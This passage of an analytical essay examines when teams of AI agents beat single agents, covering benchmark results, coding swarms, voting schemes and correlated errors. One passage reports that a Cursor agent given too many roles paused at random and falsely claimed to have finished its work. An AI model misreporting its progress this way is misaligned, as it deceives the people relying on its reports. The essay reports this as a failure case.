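These are relative changes, so +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −70.0% is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Each model attempted only 20 tasks on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, so the small differences there may well be noise.

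Across all 24 combinations of team design and benchmark, the teams did 0.3% worse on average than the single agent. This near-zero average depends on one benchmark, financial analysis, without which the teams would average about 15% worse. The range of −58.7% to +77.2% that the paper calls a 95% confidence interval is the spread of the 24 results, not the uncertainty in their mean.

### A crafting task and a financial question

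To see why the results differed so much, Kim and colleagues read the logs of individual runs. In one PlanCraft task, the agent has to make a diorite wall. A single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, move six diorite blocks into the crafting grid and craft the wall.

The centralised team split this among three agents. One researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two saved the third no work, because looking up the recipe takes a single call and every agent can already see the inventory. The orchestrator also had to write the assignments and read the reports.

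Kim and colleagues conclude that messages used up tokens the agents needed to track the recipe and the inventory. That probably explains part of the loss, but the independent agents sent each other no messages and did worst of all. This may be because each had a smaller share of the budget, or because joining three partial attempts doesn't produce a finished wall. When each action depends on the result of the last, three agents that each complete a third of the work separately may achieve nothing.

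The financial questions, by contrast, had parts that agents could begin without each other's results. A single agent searched for news about a merger, found only superficial results, then skimmed company filings and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the centralised team, one agent covered regulation and news, a second read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could spend its whole budget on one part of the question, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

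Most of the gain required no coordination. The independent team, which only joined its agents' outputs, reached about 55%, compared with 63% for the centralised team and 35% for the single agent. More research therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement, and the orchestrator for the rest. The benchmark scores answers against a list of points that experts drew up, so three joined reports may score well partly because they cover more points.

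Whether the parts of a task can be done without each other's results matters more than how difficult the task is. Financial analysis and PlanCraft are about equally complex, scoring 0.407 and 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. The scale partly reflects how much teams had already lost on each benchmark, so it wouldn't have been a fair predictor even if the scores had differed.

### What the 17-fold error amplification measures

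The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agent failed on about half the tasks, so no team could have failed even three times as often.

The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the execution logs. They also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper imply even less:

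| Design | Error amplification estimated from logs | Average success rate | Failures relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The effect of using several agents varies widely between tasks, which averages hide. On PlanCraft, independent teams raised the failure rate from 43% to 83%, while on financial analysis, centralised teams cut it from 65% to 37%. Both changes are less than twofold, far smaller than a factor of 17.

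The log-based measure is also hard to interpret. The independent design has the highest amplification, even though its agents never coordinate and Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures for it in their breakdown of errors, which builds on MAST. If the measure estimates the work caused by coordination failures, that design should score low. Decentralised teams also solved slightly more tasks than centralised teams, despite scoring 7.8 on the measure against 4.4.

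Once the other factors were taken into account, amplification did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66), and neither did its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). It was significant only in combination with the single agent's success rate. However, this is not strong evidence that amplification is unimportant. Kim and colleagues gave each design one amplification score and used it for every benchmark, and they did the same for message density, overhead and the other coordination measures. Five designs are too few to separate the effects of five such measures.

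There is better evidence that comparing the agents' work matters. The independent design is the only one in which nothing compares their work, and it was the worst team design on five of the six benchmarks. It does not represent every group of agents that work separately, since many such groups vote or have a judge choose the best answer.

### Can the results predict when a team will help?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from the model, the task and the design. It explains 37% of the variance in success across configurations left out of the fit, or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability. Measuring coordination adds very little, since a version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%.

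The regression correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out configurations on the original models. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid design would do best at web research with all three, but that design did not come first with any of them.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the significance tests they cite only support the claim that success is higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The rule depends on whether adding agents helps less on those tasks. That effect is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.084), or when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

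They also report that the rule held in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on the two benchmarks with 20 tasks per model. The published scores reproduce that figure if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four designs beat the single agent. But a score on 20 tasks depends partly on luck, so the best of four further attempts will usually beat a low score and will beat a high one less often. Chance alone would therefore make the rule look better than it is.

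The rule is still plausible because an agent that is usually right has more correct results to lose, which is also why review helps weak agents more than strong ones. But the losses from using several agents differed greatly between PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified, even though the single agent had similar success rates on both. A developer would learn more from asking whether the task divides into separate parts than from checking whether the agent's success rate is above or below 45%.

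### Were the budgets equal?

A team that does more work than a single agent should solve more tasks, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. Osmani claims in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that three focused agents "consistently outperform one generalist agent working three times as long". Kim and colleagues tested this sort of claim by giving teams and a single agent the same total number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt. Their results don't support "consistently", since every team did worse than the single agent on two of the six benchmarks.

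But the budgets may not have been equal. The centralised team solved nearly the same share of tasks as the single agent but only about a third as many per thousand tokens (21.5 compared with 67.7), so it must have used about three times as many tokens, unless the two figures count different things. Elsewhere, the paper gives the teams' token budgets as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. The iteration limits also appear unequal, at 10 for the single agent and up to 45 in total for the three agents under an orchestrator.

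If the teams did have a larger budget, the experiment is better evidence that dividing a sequential task does harm than that dividing a research task helps. The teams' loss on PlanCraft is more convincing because it came despite that advantage, but a single agent with three times the budget might also have answered more of the financial questions.

Comparisons at an equal token budget also don't measure time. Three agents searching in parallel can finish in 20 minutes what would take one agent an hour. A team can therefore be worth using even if it solves no more tasks per token.

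### Cognition and Anthropic disagree

Two companies published opposite advice in June 2025. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* quotes Yan's claim that running several agents together in 2025 "only results in fragile systems", because the decisions are too dispersed and the agents can't share enough context.

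In Yan's example, two agents build parts of a clone of Flappy Bird, a simple phone game, without seeing each other's work, and the parts don't match. Giving both agents the full task doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices that the other can't see. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan's first principle was that agents should share the full record of their work instead of individual messages. Yan repeated the argument that September in an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025), which compares splitting a coding task to a game of telephone.

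Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that search at the same time. ZenML, a software company that has summarised the system, reports that a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 with subagents on Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic's description persuaded some sceptics, including the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had doubted that running several prompts was worth the trouble when one well-written prompt could usually do the job.

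The comparison behind the 90.2% gain did not hold token use equal. The team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and differences in token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more research. The extra research is still useful, since a single context can hold only so many search results, but the gain doesn't show that a team makes better use of a given number of tokens.

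LangChain, which makes software for building agents, suggested that the two companies agreed more than the titles of their articles implied. Teams that mostly read are easier to build than teams that mostly write. Agents can read different documents without affecting each other, but two agents editing the same program can make changes that are reasonable alone and break the program when combined. Kim and colleagues' results fit this in part, with large gains on financial research and small losses on bug fixing. But web research is also mostly reading, and on that task the best team gained only 9% and the team of independent agents succeeded a third less often. Reading in parallel seems to help only if the agents can tell in advance what each should look for.

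Cognition changed its position in April 2026, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), only one agent writes code at a time, while others do things such as reviewing the code or answering a cheaper model's questions when it gets stuck. This design is consistent with most of Cognition's original argument, because a single agent still makes the decisions that could conflict.

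### Hundreds of agents writing one program

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has built teams in which many agents write code at the same time. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the first design failed. All the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing so that no two agents claimed the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

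The next design separated planning from coding. Planners studied the program and created tasks, and each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent about a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. Fortune (2026) reported that such systems were not ready for production, and Cursor never meant people to use the browser. The project shows that a large team of agents can keep making progress for a week, but not that it can produce a finished product.

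Cursor removed several components while developing its system, including the integrator, an agent that checked every worker's changes and merged them into the shared program. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes it as a single gate for hundreds of workers. At the system's peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, the integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each one. The workers could already resolve most conflicts themselves, so Cursor dropped it. Cursor also removed a judge that decided whether the work was finished, because the agents were following instructions to completion reasonably well without it.

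Merging roles could also do harm. In one version, a single agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, edit it, merge changes and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and falsely claim to have finished. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many roles at once. The final design returned planning to separate agents, which could hand parts of their plan to other planners but wrote no code.

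Lin also stopped requiring the whole program to be free of errors before each change. Under that rule, one typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it at once. The requirement doesn't scale because, by the product rule, if 200 agents each make a change that is correct 99% of the time, all 200 changes are correct only 13% of the time. Without the requirement, agents introduced errors that other agents soon fixed, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin gives no figure for that rate and recommends a final round of repairs before release. Tolerating errors works for code because agents can reverse a bad change and the compiler finds many of the errors.

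After removing the integrator, Cursor reported in July 2026 that workers were bad at resolving conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Its new system uses a neutral agent to merge the conflicting changes. Unlike the old integrator, this agent acts only when changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

Cursor compared the new system with the old one by having both rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and didn't know which tests would be used to score the result. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, depending on the models used, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

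With the model Grok 4.5, the old system recorded more than 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. But the old system also made about 70 times as many changes, so each change in the new system was not necessarily less likely to cause a conflict. Much of the old system's activity was wasted. At one point, planners that were unaware of each other had built three separate SQL packages. In the new system, agents record design decisions in shared documents, which is close to what Yan had asked for. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the test can't show how much the documents, the merging agent or anything else contributed. The test also didn't include a single agent working alone for comparison.

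The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 for planning and Cursor's Composer 2.5 for coding. It cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average when they mixed stronger and weaker models. The likely explanation is that Composer 2.5, though cheap, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

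### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, a far larger team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean so that a computer could check it.

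OpenAI divided the problem by approach, not into successive steps. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used the company's coding agent, Codex, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others, so people did some of the work of an orchestrator.

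The agents communicated infrequently relative to how much they wrote. On Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages but wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Kim and colleagues warn that communication overwhelms reasoning beyond three or four agents, but they base this on teams that exchanged about two messages for every five turns, so their warning may not apply to agents that mostly work alone. Even in their own experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with a team of seven.

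The clearest advantage here is saving time. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. Nobody has shown that the solution required that many tokens or agents, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller team on the same problem. The model was also new and much stronger than the company's public ones, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the search.

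The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution from an infinite series of layers. The remaining step was to keep the outside force smooth, which they had not managed to do. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work he did with its products. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from it helped to improve its models.

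#### What a computer-checked proof contributes

With a reliable check, a large team of agents can be useful even if each agent rarely succeeds. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 63%. But suppose 5% of the agents produce a convincing proof with a hidden mistake. Picking one of the roughly 500 proofs at random then gives about a 0.2% chance of getting a correct one. With a checker that rejects every wrong proof, the chance is 63%. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the flawed proofs, around five get through, and the chance drops to about 17%. Pass@k is therefore a useful measure for a large team only if something can identify the successful attempt.

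This can't be the whole explanation for the Navier–Stokes result. According to OpenAI, the translation into Lean came after the agents had found the proof, so it confirmed the result but did not guide the search. During the search, the agents had to judge each other's ideas in some other way.

Mathematics also helps with this because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion. An agent that receives a proof can check it without having seen how the sender found it, but an agent that receives a revenue total based on half the rows cannot check the total from the number alone. Errors should therefore spread less easily between mathematicians' agents than between a planner and a tool that returns incomplete data, though OpenAI has not published logs that would confirm this.

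Few of the tasks that companies give to agents have results that a computer can verify, but some do. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that a computer can verify that a set of security policies is consistent, or that an automated contract never exceeds a certain liability, and that both are easier than formalising new mathematics. In each case, somebody still has to state correctly what the computer should prove. As Quanta Magazine explains, Lean can establish that a statement is true, but people have to confirm that it is the statement mathematicians meant. If it isn't, neither the 10,000 agents nor the checker would detect the error.

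## Can voting and independent checks restore reliability?

A machine can be more reliable than any of its parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable computer out of switches that sometimes give the wrong output. He treated error as "an essential part of the process", and his answer included doing the same job several times and taking a vote. The reliability gained this way is the best general argument for adding components to an agent.

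### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A series system works only if every component works, so its reliability is a product, like an agent's chance of getting through a chain of steps. A parallel system works if any one component works. A majority vote falls in between. With three components that are each right 90% of the time and fail independently:

| Arrangement | What has to work | Reliability |
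|---|---|---|
| Series | All three | 72.9% |
| Majority vote | At least two | 97.2% |
| Parallel | Any one | 99.9% |

Agents that run at the same time are not necessarily parallel in the reliability sense. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) sorts workflows into sequential, parallel and feedback arrangements. Three agents that each research a third of a question run in parallel, but if the answer needs all three parts, they have the reliability of a series system. A system that is parallel in the reliability sense also needs a way to tell which component is right. Without one, developers usually fall back on a vote.

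Von Neumann's voter, which he called a majority organ, can fail too. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, and the voter reverses its own output with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the inputs are wrong 10% of the time and the voter errs 1% of the time, one vote reduces the error rate to 3.7% and a second round reduces it to 1.4%. With more rounds, it settles just above 1%, because a vote can't be more reliable than the voter. If the voter errs more than one time in six, repeated voting pushes the error rate toward 50%, which is no better than chance.

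Von Neumann got past this floor by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and taking the majority signal as the message, so that the result did not depend on any single voter. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise his result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. The parts still have to be fairly reliable. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of mathematical models of the brain, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Gács (1986) adds that stored information decays, so a machine made of unreliable parts has to keep correcting it throughout a computation.

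### What three voters add to an agent

If three independent agents vote on every step, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 97.2%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 75%. This is a much larger gain than from any single-module repair described so far, but it requires three times as many model calls.

The gain depends on the voters making different mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the time something misleads all three at once, such as an ambiguous instruction, and that their other errors are independent and bring each voter's total error rate to 10%. Half of each voter's errors are then shared:

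| Voters | Independent errors: one step | Independent errors: ten steps | Half shared: one step | Half shared: ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 94.2% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 94.9% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% |

Three voters still help a good deal, but adding more does almost nothing, because voting cannot correct a mistake that all the voters make.

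The timing of the vote also matters. If three agents each work through all ten steps alone and vote only on the final result, at least two of them are right just 28% of the time, which is worse than the 35% for a single agent. Majority voting improves reliability only when each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, which is true here for a single step but not for the whole chain.

### A million steps without an error

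*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built at the technology company Cognizant. MAKER takes this idea close to its limit. Its task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counted as failure. Language models working alone had stopped solving the puzzle reliably beyond five or six disks.

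MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. Its prompt contains the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the agent must reply with the next move and the resulting position. No agent receives the history, so old mistakes can't accumulate in its context.

For each move, the program draws several answers from the model and keeps drawing until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same one (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability:

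1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9%, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of a perfect run, a lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would in theory be enough for about 50 billion moves. A model that errs on a tenth of its moves is also usable, but for a 95% chance of a perfect run it would need a lead of eight and about ten answers per move instead of three.

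The program also throws out suspect answers before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to write long answers and break the required format. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. When the researchers instead repaired badly formatted answers, as many developers would, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

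The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and made every move correctly when an answer needed a three-vote lead to win. Another model, o3-mini, made fewer errors per move, but its higher price outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. The run needed a little over three million valid answers, nearly all of them in the first three rounds of voting. For a task of *s* steps, the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

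That efficiency comes from voting on single moves. If each move is right 99% of the time and agents vote only after producing 1,000 moves each, two agents will rarely give the same correct sequence. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same reliability would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

A million correct moves in a row is strong evidence that the voting works, though one completed run can't establish a success rate. The evidence that the errors were independent is weaker. Before the main run, the researchers had the model answer the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each pass would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily have missed a tendency to repeat a fifth of them.

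The main run contained shared errors. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, which would be extremely unlikely if every move were equally easy. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on that move, more votes would have made the mistake more certain. Requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 77% of the time on a move where the model is right 60% of the time, but only 23% of the time where it is right 40% of the time. A single move of the latter kind would probably make a million-move run fail.

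### Which tasks divide as neatly?

Several features of the puzzle made MAKER possible. The strategy, which is the one models most often suggest themselves, was known in advance and written into every prompt. The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next agent needs. Each move has one correct answer, so the program can count votes by comparing text. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle in a moment. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, leaving aside whether models can devise one.

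Some office work has these features, such as converting thousands of records from one format to another or applying a published price list to a stack of invoices. Debugging lacks them because nobody knows the steps at the start, a short note can't describe the whole state of the program, and two correct repairs rarely look the same. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model could also make mistakes.

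They also built a more general version, in which some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with clear rules. They leave open whether most valuable work can be divided this way, and whether anyone can find the division at a reasonable cost.

MAKER succeeded on a sequential task, whereas teams did badly at crafting in Minecraft, where each action also depends on the last. The difference is in how the agents hand over work. MAKER's agents work one after another and each receives the complete state, while the crafting teams split up a short task and then had to combine the pieces through messages. A sequential task can be divided into very small steps if no important information is lost between them.

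### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader claim for voting. Its system, from the company Lyzr, divides office tasks such as checking invoices and routing support tickets into small actions. Five agents do each action, a program groups answers with similar meanings, and the system uses the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds up to eight more agents. With a model that errs 5% of the time on its own, the paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the manufacturing standard called Six Sigma and would be a 14,700-fold improvement.

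The error rates appear to be calculations and not measurements. An appendix states that they follow directly from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that a majority of independent agents are wrong. They don't quite match the formula either. The last column below uses the paper's own model of correlated errors, with the correlation of 0.08 that Patel and colleagues report for agents from different model families:

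| Agents | Errors per million, as reported | By the formula, if independent | With a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | about 5,070 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | about 4,030 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | about 4,000 |

In that model, the agents are all right or all wrong together 8% of the time, and in those cases they are wrong 5% of the time. This gives 4,000 errors per million however many agents vote. That error rate is less than a twelfth of a single agent's but more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. A workflow of 100 actions would succeed about 67% of the time instead of 99.97%.

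Patel and colleagues make an algebra mistake when they conclude that a system of 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving their equation correctly shows that 11 agents would miss the target even with no correlation, and that 13 agents could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

The rule for adding agents creates another problem. As described in the paper, the system accepts an answer once 60% of the agents agree, so three of the first five can make it accept a wrong answer before it adds any others. In the paper's examples, however, the system adds agents after 3–2 and even 4–1 splits, so the actual rule may have been stricter.

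Demonstrating 3.4 errors per million would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error, and Patel and colleagues don't report how many they tested. In an older NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They add that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates either, so a designer can't simply assume independence and multiply their failure rates.

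The Six Sigma Agent may well be better than a single agent on these tasks. The arithmetic for five voters is correct under its assumptions, and an error rate of half a percent would be useful in many offices. But the 14,700-fold figure rests only on the assumption of independence.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Software engineers tested that assumption directly in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The researchers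 accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. If each program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than even the worst one had, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

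Knight and Leveson had expected something like this, because people working separately still tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, such as unusual values at the edge of a permitted range. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were strikingly similar. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment shows that a designer who multiplies the versions' failure rates together will overestimate the benefit of extra versions, but not that extra versions are useless.

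Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe used a second program as an alarm instead of a voter. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long, because the aircraft could fly and land without it. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. With two agents that are each right 90% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent and 5.3% if half are shared. So shared errors weaken an alarm too, but when the agents disagree, a person can review the case before the system acts.

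Cost used to limit N-version programming to safety-critical work, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But versions written by the same model, or by models with similar training, may differ less from one another than those 27 students' versions did.

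### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rates were 42% and about 13%.

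Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A developer who combines the best models from several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which determines how much a vote can help. Studies of actual panels test this more directly.

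*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The panel did no better than its best single judge in any meaningful way, and the nine votes contained about as much information as two to two and a half independent ones. This fits the theory in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which gives the variance of a vote when each pair of voters has a correlation ρ. From it follows the number of independent voters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

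effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.39, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. The sentence pairs were chosen because people disagree about them, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, a correlation near 0.39 between different model families is far above the 0.08 that Patel and colleagues rely on.

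*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weak models can lower a panel's accuracy even when their errors are uncorrelated, and choosing the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy. But a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 70% of the time, would have been right 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

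Models can also fail together because they received the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) recommends that designers list the possible shared causes of failure before they count reviewers. Two reviewers who are independent while a shared document is accurate may both be wrong once it is out of date. Three different models that all received half the rows of a table, as in the test of silent tool failures, would probably have agreed on the wrong total.

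### Checking each piece before the next one starts

An error that one check misses, such as a false claim, can spread to other agents before the next check catches it. Itkin (2026) studies this delay in verification in networks of agents in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*.

*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces SeqCV, which checks agents' output almost immediately. Many agent systems divide a goal into a graph of subtasks and assume that each subtask needs only the results of the ones directly before it. This assumption can fail when, for example, one agent books a flight and another books a hotel for the same trip. If the request leaves the dates open, both agents can do their own job well and still choose different weeks.

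SeqCV runs the subtasks in order and gives each one everything accepted so far. It checks whether several different models support each short stretch of new text. If they don't, the system discards that text and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30% over existing systems, and more useful work per unit of time than parallel designs, because the system doesn't have to correct the same inconsistency repeatedly.

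SeqCV drops the assumption that the subtasks are independent, but it still relies on different models not making the same factual error. The hotel agent will now receive the flight dates, which should prevent the mismatch. But if all the models wrongly treat a museum as open on Mondays, a Monday visit will stay in the plan.

Another approach is to match the remedy to the kind of failure. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built an orchestrator that classifies each failure, then retries after a timeout, repairs a badly formed request, or fetches new documents if the old ones are out of date. A verifier checks the result, and a budget limits how many attempts the orchestrator can make.

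On 100 simulated tasks with injected faults, the orchestrator succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. Its advantage was largest when the system had only one recovery attempt (94.0%, against 85.3% for retrying) and nearly vanished with five. Removing the part that classifies failures lowered success on the tasks with faults from 99.3% to 95.7%.

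The simulation sampled faults anew on each attempt, so retrying often resolved even faults caused by outdated documents, which rarely happens in practice. The results therefore probably overstate the benefit of retrying and understate the value of choosing the right remedy. The verifier accounted for 30% of the calls but made no difference to success when faults were obvious. It helped when tools returned plausible but wrong results. In those tests, the orchestrator passed on a wrong answer in 17.6% of runs without the verifier and in none with it.

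A perfect score suggests that the verifier could recognise every type of planted error, which no real verifier can do. The simulation shows how much a reliable check helps, but not how to build one. With a live model choosing the tools, all three recovery methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, and in a separate test, switching off the verifier changed the outcome of one run in 30.

### Running the code and asking for an opinion

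A checker adds most when it can catch the errors that the agent makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out what happens when a developer stacks up checkers that share a blind spot with the agent. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start and *b* the share of wrong answers that no checker of this kind ever catches. However many checkers an answer has to pass, the share of accepted answers that are right can't exceed:

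p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If an agent is right 90% of the time, its reliability can reach at most 94.7% when the checkers cannot detect half of its errors, 97.8% when they cannot detect 20%, and 99.9% when they cannot detect 1%. Adding another checker of the same kind does not reduce *b*, the share of errors the checkers cannot detect, and each checker may reject some right answers.

When another model serves as the checker, *b* can be large. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. These judges overrated weaker models, often most of all those from their own company, because they marked a mistake as correct when they would have made the same one. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves.

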